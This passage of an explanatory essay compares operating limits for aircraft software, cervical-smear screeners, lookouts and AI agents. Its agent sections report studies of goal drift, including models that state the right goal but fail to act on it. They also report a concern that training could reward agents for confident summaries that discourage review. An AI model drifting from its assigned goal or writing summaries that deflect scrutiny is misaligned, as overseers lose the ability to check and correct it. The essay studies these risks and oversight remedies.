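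This was in effect a rest rule for software. Like the driving limits, it capped continuous operation, but regulators could calculate the cap from a known mechanism and lift it once the fault was fixed. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines 12 months to install corrected software and ended the required power-downs for each aircraft once it was installed.

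Soon afterwards, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) added another requirement to power cycle the 787 repeatedly, because the aircraft might stop checking for out-of-date data after 51 days of continuous power. If a network switch also failed, both pilots could see a wrong airspeed or altitude with no sign of a problem. The old 120-day rule would not have prevented this, but switching the aircraft off once a month would have, even if nobody had known about the fault.

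The Airbus A350 needed much more frequent restarts. Airlines had reported that some of its electronics lost contact with the aircraft's network, which could happen after 149 hours of continuous power. *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1* (2018), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires a restart at least every 149 hours unless the airline installs updated software. Because the fault can occur right after that limit, this order has no margin for a missed restart, unlike the first 787 order.

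### What builds up in an AI agent

A language model's internal parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so the model does not wear out with use. But its *context*, the text it has received and written so far in a session, grows. Engineers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An AI agent, which uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, adds to its context at every step.

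Long contexts can make models less accurate even when they have all the information they need. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text into short problems, between the information and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 percent. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did far better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space as filler, it lost 7 percentage points on school maths problems and one on general knowledge.

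Researchers disagree about whether length itself is to blame. Du and colleagues found that performance fell even when they hid the filler from the model and left only a gap where it had been. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that hiding the filler itself harms performance. Liu asked small models to find a four-digit code in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, the model Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded at least 96 percent of the time when it could see neutral filler such as random words, but only about half the time when Liu hid the same filler. When the text was full of similar sentences, some of which gave a different code for the same thing, accuracy fell as low as 11 percent.

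This probably happens because a model divides a fixed amount of attention among everything in its context. Sentences that resemble the right one draw much of that attention away from it, while irrelevant text draws very little. The share of attention left on the right sentence explained between 35 and 58 percent of the variation in Liu's results, and length explained at most 8 percent.

Liu's result holds for finding facts, but length may still harm reasoning somewhat. In Liu's tests, adding about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut one model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 59 to 36 percent. For agents, though, the competing sentences are probably the bigger worry, because a long work session leaves behind old drafts, abandoned plans and outdated figures that look much like the current ones.

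Larger tests still show a decline. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Most of the models also invented more answers. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model with a restricted set of possible outputs, and found that its accuracy fell from 93.5 percent on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 percent at around 20,000. But the longer inputs came with different questions, which may have been harder.

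The strongest models can now mostly avoid the problem by keeping their contexts short. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that these models lose little or no accuracy on long tasks when the system frequently compacts the context, replacing the earlier history with a short summary. Short contexts also save companies money, since output can cost up to seven times as much with a long context.

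### Drifting from the goal

An agent may also gradually stop pursuing its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, where each step was one quarter of trading. In one test, the agents were plainly instructed to maximise profit but kept receiving messages about the environment. The researchers scored drift on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that would have put 80 percent of its budget into the right shares without pressure, but put in only 60 percent, scored 0.2. After 30 steps, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them bluntly that profit was their only goal greatly reduced the drift.

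In a harder test, the agents had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to their real goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from that goal after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to it almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

Length does not seem to have been the main cause of the drift. Most of it disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-chasing period with a single token repeated to the same length. When they replaced the agents' past replies with nonsense, the agents did worse the more nonsense there was. Agents apparently tend to continue whatever behaviour their history shows, although the researchers consider the evidence only suggestive.

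Newer models drift much less under this pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. Most models recovered in a second simulation, where they ordered patients in an emergency-room queue, so the effect depends heavily on the task. Stronger models released since may handle a history of drift better.

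### Faults that time causes and faults that only need time

The Patriot's clock, the 787's counter and a cluttered context make failure more likely as a machine keeps running. Other faults are no more likely in the hundredth hour than in the first. For example, a driverless truck might misread one rare kind of road sign. The longer it drives, the more likely it is to meet that sign, but a restart would not help it read the sign correctly.

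Suppose an agent makes an unnoticed mistake in 1 percent of its steps, however long it has been working. It will complete a 100-step task without a mistake about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). Restarting it every ten steps would not change this, because the chance of a mistake is the same at every step.

Now suppose somebody checks the work every ten steps, catches every mistake, and makes the agent redo any block that contains one. Each block is correct about 90 percent of the time, so the whole task takes about 111 steps on average, compared with about 273 if the only check comes at the end and any mistake means starting over. Real checks miss things, and mistakes may come in clusters, but checking early still saves many steps, and it saves more if one mistake leads to others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report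 for the Australian government, that early errors in a long plan compound over every later step.

Engineers can test whether running time causes a fault by giving the same work to two copies of the software, one freshly started and one that has been running for a long time. Researchers could never do this with truck drivers. The long-running copy must run long enough for the fault to appear, which for the 787's counter would have taken more than eight months unless the engineers could speed up the clock.

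### Choosing a constraint

Four constraints could replace the breaks that human workers used to impose:

| Constraint | Works well against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled restart | Clock errors, counters, cluttered contexts | Rare mistakes, and errors already in the saved work |
| Limit on task length | Long contexts, drift within a task | Counters that keep running between tasks |
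| Re-check at intervals | Mistakes in finished work, inherited drift | Sudden failures between checks |
| Drift alarm | Gradual changes that somebody can measure | Counters that work perfectly until they overflow |

A scheduled restart takes little effort and can clear faults that nobody has discovered yet, but only if it resets whatever has built up. If an agent restarts with a summary of its earlier work, the drift may carry over, so somebody should check the summary against the original instructions. Restarting every backup unit at the same time synchronizes their counters, so they can all fail together if a later restart is missed. Restarting them on different days would be safer where the design allows it.

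A limit on an agent's task length should count steps or tokens, and the right number depends on the model. Sixteen steps were too many for GPT-4o mini, but a 16-step limit would have restricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet needlessly. Any number written into a regulation would soon be out of date, so it would be better to require companies to test each new model and set the limit from the results.

An alarm could have worked at Dhahran, because the Israeli recordings showed a clear shift after 8 hours, which left 12 hours to restart the system before it began losing track of Scuds. For agents, Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring the context closely. A simple way would be to ask the agent from time to time what its goal is, and in the 2025 experiment the answers tracked the measured drift. But several of the newer models could identify the right goal and still failed to act on it, so an alarm should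 measure what the agent does.

The truck driver's limits of 11 hours on and 10 hours off would suit none of these machines. They would have kept the Patriot's clock error below 0.04 seconds, which was small enough, but they would have left the air base undefended for almost half the time, when a 90-second break would have been enough. They would have shut down a 787 about 137 times in the 120 days that the FAA allowed between power-downs. An agent might fill its context long before the 11 hours were up, and a 10-hour pause would not clear it. Hours work tolerably well for drivers because people tire at roughly similar rates and recover by resting. A limit for a machine has to be based on whatever builds up in it, whether ticks, tokens or steps, and has to specify what the break must clear.

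## Caps on how much one person may check in a day

Where people might check too quickly, regulators can limit how much they check in a day, because a limit on working hours does not stop anyone from rushing. In 1992 the United States began capping the number of cervical smears one person may check in a day, and it later adapted the cap to two generations of machines.

### From "Pap mills" to 100 slides

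A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb. A technician called a cytotechnologist checks the slide for cancer and for changes that may turn into cancer. Suspicious slides go on to a pathologist, but most slides that the technician calls negative get no second look, so a missed abnormality may go unnoticed until the woman's next test.

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on women harmed by false-negative Pap smears. *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012) says that staff at some of the laboratories involved read about 200 slides a day or more. California already had a limit of 75 slides a day, but it covered only what a laboratory could ask of its staff. The Los Angeles Times article *Pap Smears* (1988) explained that many laboratories paid by the slide and let people volunteer for more. The president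 of the technicians' state association estimated that about 150 technicians in the Los Angeles area held two jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day.

Congress responded with the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988*, which ordered the health secretary to set a maximum number of slides per person in 24 hours. Laboratories also had to record how many slides each person read and how long it took. In 1992 the health department set the maximum at 100 and required at least eight hours for that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The cap covers all of a person's jobs combined, so people can no longer get another allowance by working at a second laboratory.

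Nobody had good evidence for the daily limit of 100. Birdsong says there was "no robust data" for it, though a limit was clearly needed. In the presentation *Cytology Workload Issues*, Gutierrez (2016), an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes the figure to expert consensus.

The government's skills test allowed a much slower pace, with two hours for ten slides. Consumer groups sued because the law called for testing under normal working conditions where practicable. *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009), from CMS, the agency that enforces the cap, reports that the department then proposed testing people at 12.5 slides an hour, and that nearly all of about 760 commenters objected. They pointed out that test sets contain unusually many abnormal slides, and that the cap was a maximum, not a target. The department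 withdrew the proposal in 2000.

### Machines that choose where to look

The FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003 and the FocalPoint GS in 2008. Each scans a slide and picks out the areas, called fields of view, that are most likely to contain abnormal cells. ThinPrep picks 22 and FocalPoint picks 10. The technician looks at those fields through a microscope and, if they all look normal, can report the slide as negative without seeing the rest. If anything looks abnormal, the technician must search the whole slide.

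With less to look at, technicians could read more slides, so the FDA allowed up to 200 a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint. Faison (2012) explains how these limits were set in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*. The trials recorded each technician's slide count and hours. Analysts dropped days of under four hours and data from technicians whose accuracy had fallen. They then took an hourly rate near the top of the remaining range and multiplied it by eight, with no allowance for breaks.

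Nobody in the trials had kept up such a pace for eight hours. Elsheikh notes in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* that the fastest ThinPrep technician's rate of 230 slides a day came from working days that averaged 4.2 hours. The only laboratory whose staff worked nearly full days, at 7.8 hours, averaged 109 slides a day.

Reading 200 slides in eight hours allows 144 seconds for each. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide, checking the patient's history and entering the result take 91 of them. That leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or about 2.4 seconds per field.

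### Maximums as targets

The evidence that laboratories turned the maximum into a target is mostly testimony. Federal rules require each laboratory to set a personal limit for every technician, based on performance. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, quotes a laboratory inspector's estimate that 95 to 99 percent of technicians had the legal maximum as their limit. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, had heard rumours of owners who would not let staff leave until they had read 200 slides, but knew of nobody who worked that way.

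A survey that Elsheikh cites suggests that most laboratories stayed well below the maximum. None of the 13 hospital laboratories averaged more than 100 slides per technician per day with the imaging systems, and only 12 percent of the other 18 averaged more than 120. But the large commercial laboratories, which probably had the most to gain from speed, hardly took part.

Elsheikh and colleagues provide better evidence that speed reduces detection. They asked three technicians to work progressively faster with ThinPrep over eight weeks. The technicians' average rose from 87 to 118 slides a day, while the share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4 to 8.3 percent. Among the borderline cases they reported, the share positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, rose from 48 to 59 percent. This suggests that the technicians had begun to miss subtler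 cases, and that the drop in abnormal reports was not simply due to the later slides containing fewer abnormalities.

A second laboratory repeated the experiment with FocalPoint. Its three technicians went from checking 77 slides a day to 114, and the share they reported as abnormal fell from 15.5 to 10.5 percent. They searched 19 percent of slides in full, down from 38 percent.

Six people over a few weeks is a small sample, and they might have adapted to the faster pace with more time. Still, two laboratories with different machines got similar results. In another comparison Elsheikh describes, ThinPrep helped technicians find more high-grade changes, the kind most likely to become cancer, when they read 60 to 103 slides a day, but not when they read more. The imaging systems probably improve detection at moderate speeds, but the official maximums were far above the speeds at which anyone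 had shown a benefit.

### How to count half a slide

The instructions for the imaging systems were also unclear about how to count slides. Laboratories could count each slide once, even if the technician had looked at the fields and then searched the whole slide. A technician who did both for half of 200 slides would have searched 100 slides in full, already a whole day's allowance, and looked at the fields on the other 100.

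In July 2010 the FDA introduced a new method of counting:

- A slide on which the technician looks only at the fields counts as 0.5.
- A full search without the fields counts as 1.
- The fields followed by a full search count as 1.5.
- The total may not exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours.

The agency added that laboratories should never use the maximum as a performance target.

If a share f of the slides needs both steps and the rest need only the fields, the average slide counts as 0.5 + f, and the daily maximum is 100/(0.5 + f) slides. When a quarter of the slides need both, the maximum is 100/0.75, or about 133 slides.

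These weights are stricter than the trials implied. In the ThinPrep trial, technicians went on to a full search for 22 percent of slides. At the 200-slide limit, that makes 44 full searches, which take about 211 of the day's 480 minutes at 4.8 minutes each. The remaining 269 minutes cover the fields on all 200 slides, about 1.35 minutes per slide. That is 0.28 of the time for a full search, but the FDA rounded it up to 0.5, which Faison calls "simpler and safer".

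| Slides that need a full search | Daily maximum from trial times | Daily maximum under the 2010 method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 262 | 166 |
| 22 percent | 200 | 138 |
| 25 percent | 188 | 133 |
| 50 percent | 128 | 100 |

As an awkward side effect, the 2010 method lets technicians read more slides if they find fewer reasons for a full search, because each full search uses up a whole slide of the daily allowance. Cutting the share of slides searched in full from 25 percent to 3 percent, the lowest that Elsheikh found in the literature, would raise the daily maximum from 133 slides to 188.

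To prevent this, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, which Elsheikh chaired, recommended in 2011 that technicians search at least 15 percent of slides in full, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher. It also recommended that they screen for no more than seven hours a day and that a laboratory average no more than 70 slides per person per day by the FDA's count. If a quarter of slides need both steps, 70 by that count is about 93 actual slides.

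In 2016, Gutierrez suggested that the imaging system instead calculate separate weights for each technician from their recent working times. This would suit slow and careful people better than a single national figure. But someone who rushed for a few weeks would get lower weights, and so a higher limit, unless the system also enforced a minimum weight. Gutierrez did suggest keeping the weights within a set range.

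New York is now moving in the opposite direction from the task force. Its current limit, which is stricter than the federal one, is 80 gynaecological slides a day, or up to 96 for an experienced technician with the laboratory director's approval. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), published in August, proposes to raise the limit to 100 and abolish these approvals. The limit is prorated by hours spent examining slides, so a technician who screens for seven hours may read 70 slides now and could read 87 under the proposal.

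### When AI picks the cells

The FDA has since authorised Genius, an AI system from Hologic, which also makes ThinPrep. Genius photographs the whole slide, and a neural network selects the cells that matter most for a diagnosis. The technician sees 30 small pictures on a screen, in five rows of six, and can call up six more for each row. The user instructions, Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), require the technician to look at the whole gallery because the pictures are not ordered by importance. Technicians can also zoom in on any other part of the slide image, and should return to the glass slide if they are unsure.

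Regulators still limit how many slides a technician may read in a day, but the algorithm may process as many as the scanners can handle. Each case read on Hologic's Genius system counts as half a slide toward the 100-slide daily limit, so one technician may read 200 cases a day. Hologic's product page, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, advertises that this weighting "increases workload potential".

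A cap of 200 cases in an eight-hour day allows 144 seconds per case. In the trial reported in the FDA's decision, *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, 11 of the 12 technicians had a median time below that. The fastest had a median of 46 seconds, a pace that would allow more than 600 cases a day. The cap therefore greatly limits fast technicians, and laboratories short of staff have a strong reason to ask for a higher one.

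They could point to the FDA's finding that the faster technicians in the trial were about as accurate as the slower ones. This is weak evidence for raising the cap because it compares different people, and the faster ones may have been more skilled. In the earlier experiments, the same people found less when they sped up. The technicians in the Genius trial also read cases between other duties, and 31 to 39 percent of their slides were abnormal, compared with about 7 percent in the ThinPrep trial. Birdsong cites evidence that people are more likely to miss abnormalities when they are rare, as they will increasingly be among women vaccinated against HPV.

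Genius improved detection overall. Teams of a technician and a pathologist recognised 81.5 percent of high-grade changes and cancers as such with the AI, and 74.0 percent with a microscope alone. They also wrongly put more of the other slides in that category, 5.2 percent compared with 2.8 percent. They called cancer negative in 4 of 96 readings with the AI and 1 of 96 with the microscope alone, too few errors to show a difference. Every team read the slides with the microscope alone first and with Genius last, so practice may have slightly improved the results with the AI.

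The 1988 law also requires technicians to do all screening on the premises of a certified laboratory. This was hardly a burden when the work needed glass slides and a microscope. Digital slides can be read at home, and for a time the government allowed it. That permission ended on March 23, 2026, according to the College of American Pathologists' *News and Updates for Laboratories*. CAP Today's *In support of remote cytology workflows* (2026) reports that directors of pathology services object to the restriction because they fear it will make care less accessible and less efficient.

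A daily cap on the slides each person may check has much less effect once some slides never reach a person. *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides* (2023) tested a system that classified nearly 70 percent of slides as negative. Technicians checked 29,625 of these and agreed with 98.27 percent of the classifications. The other 510 or so slides had borderline or low-grade changes, and none had high-grade ones. If a laboratory let such a system dismiss 70 percent of its slides, a technician limited to 200 slides a day could cover about 667 women. The technician would comply with the cap, but about 467 of those women would get a result that no person had checked.

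### What else the cap protected

The cap was officially meant to reduce missed abnormalities. Together with the eight-hour minimum, it also reserved an average of 4.8 minutes of a person's attention for each slide. The limit shrinks in proportion for anyone who works a shorter day. An inspector told Paxton that even a laboratory that read one slide a year could therefore break the rule by reading it in under four minutes.

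Extra time does not change the algorithm's answer, but it still matters for the technician. Average time is a crude measure of the technician's care, however. Software could instead record whether the technician had looked at every picture before reporting a slide as negative.

The cap also limited competition on speed. In 1988 the president of a Los Angeles laboratory asked why anyone would hire a slower technician when another could reliably read 80 slides a day. A legal maximum doesn't remove the preference for faster technicians, but it stops a laboratory from undercutting careful rivals by having each person read 200. California's limit had failed to prevent this because laboratories could pay people to exceed it. Moriarty considered workload limits one of the main reasons that quality had improved since 1988, and much more effective than skills tests. That is one expert's judgement,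 and laboratories also began rechecking more of their work in those years, which may explain some of the improvement.

With AI, companies could compete in other ways, for instance by tuning an algorithm to flag fewer cells so that technicians finish sooner. For Genius, the FDA guards against this by locking the version it tested. A minimum detection rate for all such products would do more to stop manufacturers from competing this way.

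Finally, the cap limited the harm that one poor reader could do. Someone who reads 100 slides a day for 250 days a year can misread at most 25,000. A 1988 California bill would have set an annual limit directly, at 19,000 slides per person.

The cap never limited the harm a whole laboratory could do. Central Pathology in California screened nearly 700,000 smears a year, more than half of those in Southern California, and closed under pressure from state officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Lab Offers to Pay for Reanalysis of Pap Smears* reported that inspectors had found errors in 21 percent of a sample of 1,103. In a correction to *Measure on Pap Smear Standards Advances*, the newspaper clarified that state reviewers had found 143 missed signs of possible disease and no missed cancers. The laboratory disputed the findings. A widely used algorithm could spoil the work of many laboratories at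 once, just as a badly run laboratory can spoil the work of many people.

### One algorithm in every laboratory

In the Genius trial, the algorithm made the laboratories' results more alike. When screening by hand, the four laboratories detected between 72.6 and 93.1 percent of low-grade or worse changes. With Genius, the range narrowed to between 85.9 and 92.7 percent. The weakest laboratory gained 17 percentage points and the strongest lost about 7. Most patients would welcome that trade, but a technician at any laboratory is likely to miss an abnormal cell that the gallery leaves out. A fault in the algorithm could therefore affect all the laboratories together, in a common-mode failure like the one that threatened the 787's generators.

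The FDA lists this risk and relies on training, instructions, and testing before approval to control it. Locking the algorithm stops it from changing unnoticed, but also preserves any fault it already has. Hologic warns that performance may vary between laboratories and tells each one to run its own quality checks. None of these measures limits how many women a fault can affect before someone notices it.

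Suppose one algorithm reads 5 million smears a year and a fault goes unnoticed for six months. That would affect 2.5 million slides, while a poor human reader could have read at most 12,500 in the same time. At 100 slides a day each, 100 people would need a year to reread them all. A corrected algorithm could do it much faster, but some women would already have gone six months without treatment.

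A daily cap on the algorithm would not help much by itself. Like a mileage cap on driverless trucks, it would only spread the same work over more machines, and here they would all have the same fault. A more useful rule would limit how many slides a new version may handle until people have independently reread a large enough sample.

Laboratories already recheck at least 10 percent of the slides they call negative. Rechecking could reveal a fault in the algorithm, but only if the second reader searches the whole slide instead of looking at the same gallery. A second algorithm would help only if it did not miss the same cells as the first. Even then, one laboratory may see too few cases to notice a pattern. If the fault hid abnormal cells on one in every 2,000 slides called negative, a laboratory with 50,000 such slides a year would recheck 5,000 and find two or three cases, which would look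 like ordinary human error. A hundred such laboratories that pooled their results would find about 250.

Once somebody finds a fault in the algorithm, a single correction can fix it everywhere, whereas human readers who perform poorly have to be found and retrained one by one. Laboratories must already keep their slides for a set period. If they also recorded which version of the algorithm had read each slide, they would know which women to call back.

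## Rules that require a person to keep watch

Unlike a technician reading smears, who always has something to examine, a ship's lookout may have nothing to report for days and must still notice when something appears. People are bad at this kind of waiting, so it is an obvious job for machines. But companies that automate the watching usually still need people, with limits of their own, to sit in a control room or approve an AI agent's actions on a screen.

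### What a lookout does besides preventing collisions

The international collision regulations of 1972 require every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and by any other suitable means, so that the crew can judge the risk of collision. The rule is based on the premise that people's attention lapses unless someone has a duty to keep watch.

A lookout may also see a flare, hear someone shouting from the water, or smell smoke on the ship itself. The collision rule mentions none of these signs, so an engineer who read only that rule would build a system that detects only collision risks. Other rules cover some of these signs. The international training code for seafarers lists spotting ships in distress and shipwrecked people among a lookout's tasks, and the main treaty on safety at sea requires a master who learns of people in distress to go to their aid.

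The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times and to minimise any other activity. An attentive driver also hears a tyre going flat, notices that a passenger has collapsed, and may call an ambulance for a cyclist lying in a ditch. Since 2022 the convention has accepted an automated driving system in place of a driver if the system meets national rules. This change covers the driving but leaves open who should notice emergencies such as the cyclist's.

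Attentive drivers also take instructions from people in the road. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported in November that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. Engineers can add detectors for hand signals, sirens and tyre pressure, but they must first anticipate the need for each one.

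### Why people watch badly

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Mackworth sat people alone for two hours in front of a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step a second. The pointer jumped two steps at once 12 times in each half hour, and the observer had to press a key each time it did.

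Observers missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour, and 26, 27 and 28 percent in the next three. This decline in detecting rare signals over the course of a watch is called the *vigilance decrement*. Most of it came within the first hour, so a limit on hours like the truck driver's does little to prevent it. Observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. Telling people whether they had caught each signal also helped.

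Watching a clock face is duller than watching a road or a harbour, and researchers still disagree about how well results from such tests apply to real jobs. But ships' officers do fall asleep on watch. Most large ships have a bridge alarm that sounds unless the officer presses a button every few minutes. The alarm can wake a sleeping officer, but it cannot detect whether an officer who is awake is looking out of the window.

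In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the work they do worst. Designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, and leave operators the rest, which is usually watching for failures and taking over when one happens. Few people can watch a quiet display well for more than about half an hour. To take over, operators need practice they no longer get and an understanding of what the machine has been doing, which takes time to build. If the computer has the job because it decides faster or better than a person, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

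In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the software. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the employee had been looking at a phone during the trip, and that Uber had done too little to counter the complacency that comes with supervising automation.

### Supervising AI agents

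Many office workers now supervise machines too. A coding agent, for example, may ask a programmer's permission before it runs a command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that this kind of work erodes the abilities it requires.

Approval requests come so often that people stop reading them, a problem developers call approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and records of their actions faster than anyone can read them. Experienced programmers therefore take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. People who stop doing a task themselves may also lose the skill to judge it.

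Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for writing confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment. Its most relevant evidence is about programmers' shortcuts, since it comes from people supervising agents. Some of its other evidence is less relevant, such as a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. An approver's problem differs somewhat from that of Mackworth's observers, who missed signals while waiting, because an approver acts all day and may begin to approve out of habit.

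One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine leaves decisions to the reader, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise. Another objection is that better agents will need less supervision, which is probably true even if supervision gets worse. Suppose an agent's harmful mistakes fall from 100 a year to 10, while its bored reviewer goes from missing 20 percent of them to missing 60 percent. The number missed still falls from 20 to 6. But the reviewer now catches only 4 of the 10, so a company that counts on human review to stop most mistakes would be wrong.

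The paper's remedies include compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors. To plant an error, a company inserts a known mistake into the agent's output and checks whether the reviewer catches it. Airports already do this by adding false images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If a reviewer checks 200 actions a day and one in 500 is harmful, a real mistake turns up only once every two and a half days on average, and nobody may ever find out if the reviewer misses it. Four planted errors a day would give 80 tests in a month of 20 working days, enough to distinguish someone who catches 90 percent from someone who catches 70 percent. They would also give reviewers the regular feedback that helped Mackworth's observers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the scores for other purposes.

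The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to spot anomalies, avoid relying too much on the machine, and override it. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules are written with little regard for whether anyone can do this at every decision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) likewise find the oversight duties poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Many agents do not count as high-risk, and the EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

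### The people behind driverless cars

Driverless vehicles have *remote assistants*, people elsewhere who advise a vehicle or clear it to proceed when it sends a request for help. If a double-parked van is blocking a car, an assistant can look at the car's camera images and suggest a path around it. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies about these workers.

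Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one for every 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described its assistants' working hours in a letter to Markey, and several other companies did the same:

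| Company | Typical shift | Breaks and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Three or four shifts a week; breaks away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes | 10 minutes off for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Tesla | About 7.5 hours of active work | Two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch; at most 5 days in a row |
| Waymo | 9 hours | Assistants may log out for a break when tired |

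May Mobility's frequent breaks fit the research on attention best. Aurora's night shifts look riskier, for the same reasons that night driving is risky. Aurora trains its assistants to manage fatigue and forbids retaliation against those who report it, but these measures help only if the assistants notice how tired they are.

Training also varies. Motional's takes about 60 days. Waymo retests its assistants every six months, and if an assistant makes a mistake, the company immediately suspends their certification until they have retrained.

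Most of the companies stress that their assistants advise vehicles and do not drive them. Waymo adds that its assistants do not continuously monitor vehicles either. Each assistant responds to a request from one car, usually within seconds, and then waits for a request from any other car. This avoids most of the vigilance problem, but a car that fails to detect a problem will not request help, so nobody may notice. An assistant who does get a request has only seconds to understand a street that a driver would already have been watching.

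The companies also emphasise that their vehicles can reject bad advice, but this safeguard has failed at least once. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

Another concern in Markey's report is transmission delay, which at Waymo is typically 150 milliseconds each way for American centres and 250 for those abroad. Such delays matter a great deal when someone is steering a car remotely, but if the person is only advising a stopped car, an extra tenth of a second matters much less than a wait of several minutes for an available assistant.

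### How many assistants are enough?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help, so any staffing calculation has to assume a rate. Suppose 3,000 cars are on the road, each sends one request an hour on average, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. That makes 50 requests a minute, which keep 25 assistants busy on average.

Exactly 25 assistants would not be enough, because requests arrive irregularly. Assistants cannot use idle time from a quiet minute to answer requests in a busy one, so the queue would keep growing. Call centres estimate waits with the Erlang C formula. Let a be the average number of busy assistants, here 25, and N the number on duty. Let A = (a^N / N!) × N/(N − a), and let S be the sum of a^k / k! for k from 0 to N − 1. The chance that a request has to wait is then A/(S + A), and the average wait is that chance times the handling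 time, divided by N − a.

| Assistants on duty | Share of time each is busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 96% | 78% | 23 seconds |
| 28 | 89% | 46% | 4.6 seconds |
| 30 | 83% | 25% | 1.5 seconds |
| 35 | 71% | 4% | 0.1 seconds |

Thirty assistants would therefore be plenty on a normal day. But if each car requested help every 20 minutes instead of every hour, the work would keep 75 people busy, so 70 could not keep up. Without knowing the request rate, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether 70 assistants are too few.

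The formula also assumes that the cars ask for help independently of one another. Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic signals in a city with 1,000 of the cars. Each of these cars then asks for help after every five minutes of driving and stands still until it gets an answer. The other 2,000 ask as often as before. If no car had to wait, there would be 233 requests a minute, but 30 assistants can answer only 60 a minute and 70 can answer only 140.

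The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car makes no new requests. If a car waits an average of W minutes for an answer, each city car makes one request every 5 + W minutes and each of the others one every 60 + W minutes. With 70 assistants, the queue settles when 1,000/(5 + W) + 2,000/(60 + W) = 140, so the average wait is about 4.2 minutes. The last row below assumes that requests take twice as long to handle during the emergency.

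| Assistants on duty | Handling time | Average wait for an answer | City cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 seconds | 23 minutes | 820 |
| 70 | 30 seconds | 4 minutes | 460 |
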